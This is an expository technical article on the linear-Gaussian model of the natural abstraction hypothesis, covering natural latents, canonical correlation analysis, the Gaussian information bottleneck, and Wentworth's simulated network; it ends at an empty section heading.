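# The linear-Gaussian model of natural abstraction

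## Natural abstraction and why the Gaussian case is studied

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that large physical systems have small summaries, and that many different minds come to use the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), has developed it since the early 2020s. If the hypothesis holds, an AI system that learns from the same world as people should form many of the same concepts, and people could hope to find those concepts inside the system. The linear-Gaussian model is the simplest mathematical setting for studying the hypothesis. Each variable is a weighted sum of other variables plus noise that follows a bell curve, so questions that are intractable in other settings can be answered with matrix arithmetic.

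The usual example is a gear turning in a gearbox. A complete description would list the position and velocity of every atom, but almost none of that information matters elsewhere in the machine, whereas the rotation speed does. Wentworth points out in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that the rotation speed can also be estimated from many parts of the gear. Averaging the motion of the atoms in one small patch of metal about the gear's centre gives a fair estimate of the whole gear's speed, and another patch gives about the same answer. The thermal jitter of a single atom can't usefully be estimated from a distant patch, and once the overall rotation is known, the remaining motions of far-apart pieces are statistically independent.

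### Two claims in one hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023) splits the hypothesis into two claims that people tend to conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis describes natural abstractions mathematically, as functions of information that is present in many parts of a system at once, such as the gear's rotation.

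Either claim could be true without the other. Minds might converge because they have similar architectures or goals, with redundancy playing no special part. And redundancy only narrows the set of candidate concepts, so something else must select among them. A gear's temperature is as redundant as its rotation speed, and so is any weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous family of redundant quantities that nobody uses.

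The physical argument for a small pool is fairly persuasive. Interactions are local, so information about one place reaches a distant place only through many layers of matter. Each layer adds noise, and only information that passes through them nearly intact arrives. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, while the movement of each hair is lost in the noise before it could affect the mouse in any predictable way.

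Lang and colleagues' survey found more mixed evidence for universality. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, and researchers can often align the representations of one network with those of another. But separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently, and small networks learning the same algebraic task formed different representations even with the same architecture and data order. Wentworth told Lang and colleagues that he was less confident in the particular formal definitions of redundancy than in most of the agenda's other claims.

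### Two cameras in one room

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. Alice sees only feed X, and Bob sees only feed Y. These feeds are the two views.

Take a single number from each, say the brightness of one pixel. Their covariance is

Cov(X,Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])],

where E denotes an average. It is positive when the two numbers tend to be above their averages together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. For whole feeds, the covariances of every pixel in X with every pixel in Y form a matrix, the cross-covariance Σ_XY.

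Covariance captures only straight-line dependence. If X follows a bell curve centred on zero and Y = X², the covariance is zero, although X fixes Y completely. Mutual information registers dependence of any kind:

I(X;Y) = E[log₂ p(X,Y) / (p(X)p(Y))].

This is the average number of bits by which seeing one feed reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, meaning p(x,y) = p(x)p(y). A fair coin flip and a perfect record of it share one bit. If the record is wrong a tenth of the time, they share about 0.53 bits. If an elephant is in the room, Alice can get a good idea of what Bob's screen shows from her view of the elephant's front, so the feeds share a lot of information.

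A latent, written Λ, is a variable that we don't observe directly but use in a model to explain the ones we do. Here it might be "what is in the room". X and Y are conditionally independent given Λ when p(x,y|λ) = p(x|λ)p(y|λ) for every value λ. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Λ) measures how far they are from conditional independence.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural when it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that X and Y be independent given Λ, so that Λ accounts for all the agreement between the feeds. Redundancy requires that each feed alone be enough to work out Λ. Real latents meet these conditions only roughly, and *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) puts both shortfalls in bits:

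- mediation error: I(X;Y|Λ), the information the feeds still share once Λ is known;
- redundancy error: I(Λ;Y|X) for Alice, what Bob's feed would add about Λ to someone who already has hers, and I(Λ;X|Y) for Bob.

The conditions are hard to satisfy together. Either feed clearly shows that there is an elephant, but that fact leaves much of the agreement between the feeds unexplained, since both also depend on where the animal stands and which way it faces. Its exact position and posture would explain the rest, but neither feed alone is enough to determine them.

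The 2025 paper defines the redundancy error differently, as the entropy H(Λ|X), which is all the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X. This includes any private randomness in Λ that neither X nor Y could reveal, whereas I(Λ;Y|X) counts only the uncertainty that Y would resolve, and so is never larger. The entropy version is close to useless for a continuous latent, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that pass the looser mutual-information test stochastic and those that pass the entropy test deterministic. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), they offered a prize for a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies a comparably good deterministic one. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, gave a computer-checked proof for variables with finitely many values, showing that the total error grows by at most a constant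 factor, at first 1771 and since reduced to 96. Gaussian variables take infinitely many values, so the proof does not cover them directly.

### What one agent can guarantee about another's concepts

These two conditions matter because of a theorem about translation. Let Alice and Bob now be two agents who each build a model of X and Y. Their models make the same predictions about X and Y but may contain different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B. The theorem concerns when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

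Wentworth and Lorell assume that both latents satisfy mediation. They conclude that Alice has the guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

In the exact case, suppose Λ_A is redundant, so that Λ_A = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g. Given any value of Bob's latent Λ_B, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are too. But f(X) and g(Y) are also equal, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Λ_B therefore determines a single value of Λ_A, so Λ_A is a function of Λ_B. Conversely, suppose Λ_A is a function of every latent Bob could choose. He could choose X, since X and Y are independent given X, or he could choose Y. Λ_A must therefore be a function of X alone and also of Y alone, so it is redundant.

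The theorem is usable because it tolerates error. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1000 times and then 1000 times more. The majority result of the first batch can almost always be recovered from the second, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left. The batches are independent given the bias, so by the general bound, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority result.

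The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, however. The agents must agree on how to divide the world into X and Y, and Bob's latent must explain all the dependence between X and Y. The agents must also agree on their predictions, which is the most delicate assumption. According to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, natural latents may not survive even fairly small differences between two agents' distributions. The theorem also does not guarantee that a natural latent exists, and many pairs of views have no useful one.

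### Why the general problem is hard

Finding the abstractions in a given model of the world requires knowing which details of X affect predictions about a distant Y. In *Background: Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) describes the task as finding which values of X lead to the same probability distribution over Y, for many choices of X and Y in a large network of variables. Each distribution is a sum over every combination of values that the variables in between could take, and n two-valued variables have 2ⁿ combinations.

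In general the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, whereas the more familiar NP problems ask only whether a solution exists. This is a worst-case result, and Wentworth notes that particular systems may be tractable in practice. Still, anyone running experiments needs approximations from the start.

When X and Y are small and their joint distribution is known, computing the two errors of a proposed latent is routine. Finding the best latent is still hard, because it means searching over every random variable that one could attach to X and Y, and for most distributions no formula gives the result. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) studies the jointly Gaussian case because there is a formula for the smallest possible errors in that case.

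### What the bell curve makes easy

Variables are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Their means and covariances determine the entire distribution. For 50 variables, that takes 1,325 numbers, whereas an arbitrary distribution over 50 two-valued variables takes about 10¹⁵.

Conditioning becomes matrix algebra. If μ denotes means and Σ covariances, then after observing X = x the variable Y is again Gaussian, with

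mean μ_Y + Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ (x − μ_X) and covariance Σ_YY − Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XY.

The observed value x affects only the mean of the prediction, and does so linearly. Wentworth's hard question of which values of X lead to the same predictions therefore has a simple answer here. Two values x and x′ lead to the same predictions exactly when Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ (x − x′) = 0. A standard computer can check this condition for thousands of variables. The same matrices also yield the canonical correlations, a short list of numbers that fully describes what two Gaussian views share.

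Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, which rules out cases like Y = X², where X and Y can be uncorrelated but dependent. If X, Y and Λ are jointly Gaussian, Λ mediates between X and Y exactly when Σ_XY = Σ_XΛ Σ_ΛΛ⁻¹ Σ_ΛY. The mutual information between two scalar jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

In a small example, Λ is one quantity in the room with variance 1, and each camera records Λ plus its own independent Gaussian noise of variance ¼. The feeds then have correlation 0.8 and share 0.74 bits. Given Λ, only the independent noises remain, so the mediation error is zero. Alice's feed reduces the variance of Λ from 1 to 1/5, and adding Bob's would reduce it to 1/9. The redundancy error is therefore ½ log₂((1/5)/(1/9)), or about 0.42 bits. Λ fully explains the correlation between the feeds, but one feed is far from enough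 to determine it. No other choice of Λ removes this problem completely, because noisy Gaussian views have no exact natural latent except a constant.

Wentworth expected the linear-Gaussian approximation to be good for systems with smooth dynamics and little noise, such as a solid object whose pieces push on each other elastically while heat jostles them. This is reasonable because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, and a linear function of Gaussian noise is Gaussian. The argument doesn't apply to a room that contains either an elephant or a piano, where the important fact is which of the two is there. Covariances can still be computed in that case, but they no longer determine what the two feeds share. So for each theorem proved in the Gaussian case, it remains open whether the result holds for abstraction in general or only for Gaussian variables.

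## How a low-rank cross-covariance becomes the shared summary

When two views are jointly Gaussian, the rank of their cross-covariance determines whether they have a small shared summary. The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of linearly independent rows it has. If the cross-covariance between Alice's feed and Bob's has rank r, then r weighted sums of Alice's pixels contain all the information her feed has about his.

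### Why rank limits what the views share

By the rule for Gaussian conditioning, what Alice sees affects her prediction of Bob's feed only through the product Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ x. If each feed has 1,000 pixels, this product has 1,000 entries. But if Σ_YX has rank r, it factors as

Σ_YX = BC,

where B has only r columns and C only r rows. Now define

T = C Σ_XX⁻¹ X.

T is a list of r numbers, and the mean of Alice's prediction is μ_Y + B(T − E[T]). She can keep only T and predict Bob's feed exactly as well as she could from her whole feed, X. X and Y are therefore independent given T, so T satisfies the mediation condition with no error. X satisfies it too, but T might have only three numbers instead of X's 1,000.

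A summary made of weighted sums of x needs at least r of them. With fewer, some change to x would leave every sum the same but alter the prediction of Y, so the summary would lack information relevant to Y.

The cross-covariance has low rank when everything the views have in common passes through a few quantities. If d hidden variables in the room affect both feeds linearly, and the rest of each feed is independent noise, the rank is at most d. The same bound applies to a chain in which X can influence Y only through d variables in between.

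Time can play the role of distance. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, study a mass on a spring subject to friction and random forces. The mass's present position and velocity contain everything in its past that helps predict its future. So although the past is a continuous curve, with infinitely many variables, the cross-covariance between past and future has rank at most two, however many moments one records.

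Covariances estimated from a finite recording almost never have exactly low rank, because sampling error makes singular values that should be zero slightly nonzero. Real systems may also have a long tail of weak connections with no clean cut-off, a possibility Wentworth examined in simulated networks. In practice, one needs a way to rank the connections by importance and work out how much is lost by ignoring the weak ones.

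### From one matrix to independent pairs

Harold Hotelling developed such a method, canonical correlation analysis, in the 1930s. Gastpar and Sula's *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) describes it as a change of coordinates followed by a matrix decomposition.

The change of coordinates is whitening, which replaces a view's variables with uncorrelated ones of variance 1:

X̂ = Σ_XX^(−1/2) (X − μ_X) and Ŷ = Σ_YY^(−1/2) (Y − μ_Y).

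All the covariance that remains is between the views, in the matrix

K = Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2).

The singular value decomposition factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, where the rotations may include reflections. For K, this gives K = U P Vᵀ, where U and V are the rotations and P has the canonical correlations ρ_1 ≥ ρ_2 ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

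Rotating the whitened views gives new variables a = UᵀX̂ for Alice and b = VᵀŶ for Bob. Each component still has variance 1. a_i has correlation ρ_i with b_i and is uncorrelated with every other component, and therefore independent of them because the variables are jointly Gaussian. This separates the two 1,000-pixel feeds into pairs (a_i, b_i), called modes, that can be studied one at a time. Whitening is invertible, so K has the same rank as Σ_XY, and exactly r of the canonical correlations ρ_i are positive.

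The first correlation, ρ_1, is also the highest correlation that any weighted sum of Alice's pixels can have with any weighted sum of Bob's. If unit vectors u and v are the weights on the whitened views, the correlation between the two sums is uᵀKv. For a given u, the best v points along Kᵀu, and the maximum over u is then the top singular value of K, which is ρ_1. Repeating the search among sums uncorrelated with the first pair gives ρ_2, and so on.

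The shared information follows quickly. Whitening and rotation lose nothing, because one can undo them. Information adds up across independent pairs, so the formula for a single Gaussian pair extends to the whole feeds:

I(X;Y) = −½ Σ_i log₂(1 − ρ_i²).

The formula also gives the mediation error of a latent that accounts fully for the first d modes and ignores the rest, if the sum is taken over only the ignored modes. Ignoring one weak mode adds little error, but ignoring many can add a lot. A thousand modes with ρ = 0.1 share 7.25 bits in total, slightly more than six modes with ρ = 0.9. A plot of only the largest few correlations can therefore make it look as if a small summary exists when none does.

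### Large covariance, little shared information

Decomposing Σ_XY directly, without whitening, can give the wrong result, as a small example shows. Let each view have two variables. x₁ and y₁ each have variance 100, and their covariance is 10. x₂ and y₂ each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. All other covariances are zero.

The second pair accounts for about 165 times as much mutual information as the first, even though the raw cross-covariance has singular values of 10 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second. The first pair's correlation is only 10/100 = 0.1, which amounts to 0.007 bits, while the second pair's is 0.9, or 1.20 bits.

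The raw ranking also depends on the units of measurement. If x₁ and y₁ are lengths in centimetres, converting them to metres divides their covariance by 10,000. The first pair then falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom, although the correlations stay at 0.1 and 0.9.

Principal component analysis (PCA), probably the most common way to summarise a set of variables, has a related problem because it finds the weighted sums with the greatest variance within one view. In this example, the first principal component of X is x₁, which has 99% of the variance but only 0.6% of the information X has about Y. Similarly, a lamp flickering beside Alice's camera could dominate her principal components without affecting Bob's feed. PCA is the right tool for reconstructing X from a few numbers, but natural abstraction concerns what X has in common with something far away.

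However, whitening magnifies directions in which a view barely varies, and the variation in those directions may be mostly measurement noise. It also requires an invertible covariance matrix, and the one estimated from a short recording may not be invertible. With fewer recorded frames than pixels in the two feeds combined, canonical correlation analysis finds perfect correlations even between unrelated feeds. The formula for I(X;Y) is exact when the covariances are known, but estimates of the ρ_i from limited data tend to be too high.

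### The latent variable behind the correlations

So far canonical correlation analysis has been a recipe for manipulating matrices. Bach and Jordan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, showed that the same modes come out of fitting a model with a latent variable. In their model Λ is a list of d independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and

X = μ_X + W_X Λ + ε_X

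Y = μ_Y + W_Y Λ + ε_Y.

The matrices W_X and W_Y describe how Λ affects each feed. The noise terms ε_X and ε_Y are independent of Λ and of each other, but within each term, the noise on different pixels can have any variances and correlations.

PCA also has a latent-variable version, which Michael Tipping and Christopher Bishop published in 1999 and Bach and Jordan used as their template. It has a single view and noise with the same variance in every direction, so the latent has to account for every direction in which the data vary unusually much. In Bach and Jordan's model, ε_X can account for the flickering lamp, so Λ only has to explain the agreement between the feeds.

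Bach and Jordan fitted the model by maximum likelihood. The fitted model reproduces the covariances within each view exactly and keeps only the d strongest modes of the cross-covariance. Their proof also implies that including mode i raises the average log-likelihood per observation by −½ log₂(1 − ρ_i²) bits, which is that mode's contribution to the mutual information.

The fit does not determine Λ uniquely. For a single mode, let m_X be the correlation of Λ with Alice's canonical variable and m_Y its correlation with Bob's. The fit requires only that m_X m_Y = ρ, with neither correlation above 1. If ρ = 0.9, Λ could be Alice's canonical variable, with m_X = 1 and m_Y = 0.9, or Bob's, or something in between that has correlation about 0.95 with each. All these models make the same predictions about the feeds and satisfy mediation exactly. Bach and Jordan single out the in-between choice because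 it leaves the most uncertainty about the feeds given Λ. With several modes, rotating the components of Λ into one another also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Two agents could therefore agree on every prediction and still use different latents. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem addresses this situation. The best estimate of any of these latents from X still depends on the same d weighted sums of X, and the best estimate from Y depends on the same d weighted sums of Y, so the data determine the space of possible summaries more firmly than they determine any one summary in it.

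### Modes enter one at a time

A learner with limited memory may be unable to store all r sums precisely. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a way to define the best such a learner could do. The learner compresses X into T, choosing T to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term measures the size of the description T, and I(T;Y) measures how useful it is for predicting Y. The number β sets the trade-off between them, with a high β favouring prediction over brevity. For continuous variables, finding the best T generally requires solving coupled nonlinear equations.

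Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005) solved the jointly Gaussian case exactly in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*. The best T consists of Alice's canonical variables, which are weighted sums of X, plus Gaussian noise. Mode i enters T with weight zero when β reaches 1/ρ_i², and its weight grows as β rises further. A mode with ρ = 0.9 enters at β = 1.23, and one with ρ = 0.1 enters at β = 100. Because each mode's weight starts at zero, T changes smoothly even though its number of dimensions increases in whole steps.

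These thresholds come from diminishing returns. Suppose the learner spends R bits describing one of Alice's canonical variables, which has correlation ρ with its partner in Bob's feed. The description then provides

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²(1 − 2^(−2R)))

bits about Y. At the start, each bit spent returns ρ² bits, and the return falls from there. The learner does best to spend everything on the strongest mode until its return has dropped to ρ_2², and only then to begin on the second.

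Chechik and colleagues plot a case with four modes, whose squared correlations are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their formulas give the following, with information in bits.

| Squared correlation ρ_i² | Information the mode shares | β at which it enters | Size of description, I(X;T), at which it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 3.33 | 2.81 |
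| 0.1 | 0.08 | 10.00 | 5.73 |

When the fourth mode enters, T already contains 2.19 of the 2.49 bits that X has about Y. T needs to keep relatively few bits about X to capture most of this information, but it needs many more to capture the last part.

Galstyan and colleagues found a simple rule for the last column. A new mode enters when the information still to be gained from each mode in use equals the total the new mode could provide. When the description reaches 1.58 bits, the first mode has provided 1.16 of its 1.66 bits, and the remaining 0.50 bits equal the second mode's total. After that, the learner divides any extra capacity equally among the modes in use. Galstyan and colleagues compare this to particles filling boxes of different sizes, where the smaller box starts to fill once the space left in the larger box equals the smaller box's volume.

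Their spring example shows what a mode can look like physically. With friction and the forecast interval both set to 1 in the model's units, the equations give canonical correlations of 0.93 and 0.40 between the present and future states. The first mode accounts for 1.44 bits of shared information and the second for 0.12. The first mode combines position and velocity, with position weighted about twice as heavily. A forecaster with very little memory should store that combination, which neither a position nor a velocity measurement gives on its own, and should add a second number only when it can store more than about 2.5 bits.

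The order in which modes enter depends little on how we measure information. In *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023) replaced mutual information with measures based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences, which are other ways to quantify the difference between two distributions. The best representations generally changed, but the transitions occurred at the same values of β. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) treats the Gaussian bottleneck as a measure of complexity, with β controlling the number of dimensions.

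The bottleneck compresses only X, with the aim of predicting Y. Gastpar and Sula arrive at the same modes from a problem that is symmetric in X and Y. They look for the latent that carries the least information about X and Y together while leaving a mediation error of at most γ. At γ = 0, the latent has to cover every mode. As γ grows, modes drop out, weakest first. In the example with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, the weak pair drops out once γ reaches 0.0145 bits. This threshold is twice the weak pair's mutual information, because the best latent splits the permitted error evenly between the two modes.

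These results are encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Learners with different capacities end up with nested summaries, since any mode worth keeping at a small capacity is also worth keeping at a larger one. Alice, who compresses X to predict Y, and Bob, who compresses Y to predict X, also arrive at matching halves of the same modes. But Alice's first number has correlation ρ_1 with Bob's, so the two coincide only if ρ_1 = 1.

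The agreement also depends on what the learners are trying to predict. If Alice is predicting a third region Z rather than Y, the relevant matrix is Σ_XZ, which may pick out quite different sums of her pixels. The physical argument for natural abstraction is that distant regions tend to receive the same few quantities. That would make the different cross-covariances pick out similar sums, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

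### What happens when the boundary moves

All of these results assume that the variables have already been divided into X and Y. How much does the choice of division matter?

An invertible linear change of variables within a view leaves every ρ_i the same, though it can completely change the principal components. If Alice replaces X with AX for some invertible matrix A, for example by changing her units or mixing her pixels together, whitening undoes the change except for a rotation, and rotations don't change singular values.

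Mutual information stays the same under any invertible change to a view, including a nonlinear one. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) uses this fact to extend results about Gaussian variables to variables that become jointly Gaussian after each is transformed separately. For example, a camera that distorts brightness without merging any two levels doesn't change the shared information. The extension doesn't cover data in coarse categories, such as survey answers on a rating scale, because rounding is irreversible.

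A nonlinear change of variables can reduce every cross-covariance to zero without losing any shared information. In an example from Gastpar and Sula, Alice and Bob each have two coin flips. Their first flips are correlated with each other, and their second flips are independent of everything. Each of them then replaces the first flip with a record of whether their own two flips differ. This step is reversible, so no information is lost. But every covariance between Alice's variables and Bob's is now zero, so canonical correlation analysis detects no relationship between them. If the original first flips agree nine times in ten, Alice's and Bob's variables still share 0.53 bits of information.

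Redrawing the boundary between the views can do more damage, even when everything is Gaussian and every change is linear. Let X and Y be single numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, which share 1.20 bits. Now describe the same system by the sum S = X + Y and the difference D = X − Y. Their covariance is

Cov(S,D) = Var(X) − Var(Y) = 0,

so S and D are independent and share no information at all. The new description is complete, since X = (S + D)/2 and Y = (S − D)/2. What has gone is the sharing.

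The same trick works on any jointly Gaussian system. The principal components of both views taken together are independent of one another, so any division of them into two groups gives views with nothing in common. A rotation can also make independent variables correlated. For example, if two independent Gaussian variables have variances 1.9 and 0.1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new variables with correlation 0.9.

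Lang and colleagues raised this problem as an objection to every definition of natural abstraction that Wentworth had proposed. Their example is a pair of particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. The positions are redundant because each one reveals the sign of the other. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance vector between them, which removes the redundancy. Lang and colleagues knew of no good theory for finding the right variables. They also point out that adding copies of variables changes how redundant a system is. In the Gaussian model, copying one of Alice's pixels into Bob's feed creates a mode with ρ = 1 and infinite shared information.

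Wentworth replied that the local, causal structure of the universe strongly favors one way of dividing it up. On this view, variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space make no sense, and an agent wouldn't normally sense such mixtures. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but Wentworth argued that this choice doesn't affect the abstractions.

The Gaussian model supports the second part of this reply, at least for linear descriptions, because redescribing a patch is an invertible change within a view and leaves the ρ_i unchanged. The model also shows that a slightly misplaced boundary does little harm. Rotating the axes of X and Y by an angle θ reduces the shared information by −½ log₂(1 − ρ² sin² 2θ) bits. With ρ = 0.9, a rotation of 5 degrees reduces it from 1.20 bits to 1.18, one of 20 degrees reduces it to 0.90, and one of 45 degrees removes it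 entirely. So agents who draw the boundary in roughly the same place should find roughly the same modes.

Whether physics rules out the bad divisions is harder to settle. One of the three critics answered that describing many particles by their centre of mass and each one's distance from it seems perfectly reasonable, although it mixes variables from across the system. The critic added that many local changes of variables, made in overlapping neighbourhoods, can combine into one that involves a large part of the system.

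Even the two-particle case gives Wentworth's side some support. The centre of mass is the kind of quantity a theory of abstraction ought to find, and someone who starts from positions finds it as the thing the two particles share. In the other description, it is one of the starting variables, so it appears in only one place and doesn't count as redundant. A definition based on sharing can't pick it out there, so anyone using that definition has to justify starting from positions. Locality seems a good justification for gears and camera feeds. It is much weaker for a company's accounts or a neural network's internal activations, where the variables may have no natural positions in space.

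The disagreement remains open. In a later review, a coauthor of the critique still stood by it. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem doesn't settle the disagreement because it takes the division as given.

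## What survives distance in a simulated Gaussian network, and why linearisation stalled

Locality, which Wentworth used to rule out bad divisions, also suggests why shared summaries should be small. In a Gaussian system, each noisy layer between two regions weakens the modes passing through it. The weak modes fade first, so only a few survive over a long distance. For a simple chain of layers, one can calculate how quickly this happens. Wentworth tested whether it also happens in a large random network and then tried to extend the method to nonlinear systems.

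### Correlations multiply along a chain

Let X_0, X_1, X_2 and so on be successive layers, where each depends on the past only through the layer just before it. X_1 then mediates between X_0 and X_2, which for Gaussian variables means

Σ_02 = Σ_01 Σ_11⁻¹ Σ_12.

After whitening, this becomes K_02 = K_01 K_12, so the whitened cross-covariance over a long distance is the product of the single-step matrices.

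The simplest chain is stationary, so every layer has the same distribution and every step has the same K. Suppose its modes are also aligned, meaning that the component of a layer that best matches the previous layer also best predicts the next. Each mode then forms its own chain, and a per-step correlation of ρ becomes ρⁿ after n steps. Two modes with per-step correlations of 0.99 and 0.8 give the following results.

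| Steps | Correlation, strong mode | Bits shared | Correlation, weak mode | Bits shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 2.83 | 0.800 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 1.23 | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The strong mode accounts for about four times as much information as the weak one after one step, and about 150 times as much after ten.

The rank of K is still two at every distance, because no power of 0.8 is zero. But the number of modes that matter falls with distance. Suppose a layer has 99 modes, with per-step correlations of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. After one step, 89 of them have a correlation above 0.1. This drops to 20 after ten steps, 4 after fifty, 2 after a hundred and none after three hundred. Distance therefore produces a small summary only over a certain range, beyond which almost no correlation remains.

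The mode that one step transmits best need not be the one that the next step transmits best. If one step transmits component A with correlation 0.99 and component B with 0.8, and the next step swaps these values, both components arrive with correlation 0.79. However the modes line up, the top correlation over a chain can't exceed the product of the top correlations for its steps. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2014) gives a version of this bound that holds for any chain, Gaussian or not. It uses the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of one variable can have with any function of another.

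Information can fade much more slowly in nonlinear systems than in linear ones. Polyanskiy and Wu study a signal that passes through n relays, with Gaussian noise added at each stage and a limit on the signal's average power. The best linear scheme retains a correlation that shrinks exponentially with n, while well-designed nonlinear relays can keep an amount of information proportional to log log n / log n. Nonlinear relays can do better because they can remove some of the noise, whereas a linear relay can only rescale the signal and noise together. So a system that repairs its signals, as a cell does when it corrects errors in copied DNA, can carry details much further than a linear-Gaussian model would predict.

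Even so, the idea that only a few modes survive distance also applies beyond Gaussian variables. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) applies the information bottleneck to a block of a physical system, compressing the block while keeping information about its surroundings beyond a buffer zone. When the buffer is thick, the best compression depends on the block only through the quantity whose correlations decay most slowly with distance. The renormalisation group, physicists' standard method for finding what matters at large scales, also identifies this quantity as the most relevant.

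The quantity enters the compressed description when β reaches about 1/ε², where ε is a number below 1 raised to the power of the buffer's thickness. In the Gaussian chain, a mode enters at 1/(ρⁿ)², so ε corresponds to ρⁿ. Gordon and colleagues checked their formula on a small Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down. The predicted threshold closely matched the numerical one, and the surviving quantity was the magnetisation, which measures how far the spins favour one direction.

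### A network of 50,000 variables

Real regions rarely form a sequence of aligned layers. In 2021 Wentworth simulated a linear-Gaussian network of about 50,000 variables spread over a plane. The network was a Delaunay triangulation, which joins scattered points to their neighbours in a mesh of triangles. Arrows on the mesh determined which neighbours entered each variable's weighted sum, and the weights were drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. Wentworth used a plane because most pairs of points on it are far apart, as they are in physical space.

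He then picked three neighbourhoods at random and calculated the covariance matrix between the first, which had 109 variables, and the second, which had 129. At most seven of its singular values were distinguishable from zero. For the first and third neighbourhoods, at most eight were. He thought the true number was probably about three in both cases. A few weighted sums of the first neighbourhood's variables therefore contained everything in it that was relevant to either of the others.

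The count was uncertain because of rounding error. Wentworth generally trusted this kind of calculation to about eight digits, so a singular value less than about a hundred-millionth of the largest might have been zero. The slides for a talk on the same idea, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, list five singular values: 598,000, 121, 0.191, 0.00103 and 0.000201. Each of the first three is at least 180 times the next, but the fourth is only about five times the fifth. The last two are also below the hundred-millionth threshold, so only the first three can be distinguished from zero.

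The summary also stayed much the same when the target changed. Wentworth compared the weighted sums of the first neighbourhood that were relevant to the second with those relevant to the third. The two leading sums in each set matched almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.996. The next few were also strongly correlated, and the rest were noise. The algebra doesn't guarantee this similarity, because it allows each distant target to depend on quite different sums.

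Wentworth checked whether the common summary was trivial. In a network like this, the variables on a neighbourhood's boundary carry all the information inside it that is relevant to any target outside, so they would always provide a common summary. He kept the neighbourhood's centre fixed and expanded its radius. The number of boundary variables grew but the number of summary variables stayed flat, so the summary was not just a list of the boundary variables.

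Two choices in the set-up could have favoured the result, the first being to place the points on a plane. When Wentworth instead used an Erdős–Rényi graph, which connects pairs of points at random regardless of position, any two neighbourhoods were only a few steps apart. The summaries grew to about 10 or 12 variables and matched across targets only some of the time. This fits the explanation that distance keeps the summaries small and makes them match.

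The second choice was the size of the weights. With small weights, noise destroyed all information over distance, and with large weights, the whole system moved together as one giant component. Both cases have small summaries for uninteresting reasons. Wentworth set the weights at the critical point between them, expecting that a system with small summaries there would have them everywhere. This seems plausible as a rule of thumb, but he gave no proof.

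The evidence is weaker than it looks from the round numbers. Wentworth described individual runs and gave no statistics across them. He reported that other runs were similar, with sometimes 2, 4 or 5 summary variables and occasional failures when two neighbourhoods were close together or overlapped. He also used raw covariances, whose singular values can misrepresent how much information each mode carries. Whitening wouldn't change the rank. It probably wouldn't turn a singular value of 0.001 into a strong correlation, because every variable has its own noise, so no direction within a neighbourhood should have a tiny variance for whitening to magnify.

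The match across targets is more vulnerable because the raw cross-covariance equals Σ_XX^(1/2) K Σ_YY^(1/2), and its first factor is the same whichever distant neighbourhood is the target. If the first neighbourhood has very large variance in one direction, that factor alone can make the leading sums more alike across targets. Variances in these networks can be very large, since a covariance of 598,000 requires a variance at least that large in one of the two regions. Comparing canonical variables instead would show how much of the 0.996 comes from what the neighbourhoods share and how much from the variance within one of them.

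### Why the method did not extend to chaos

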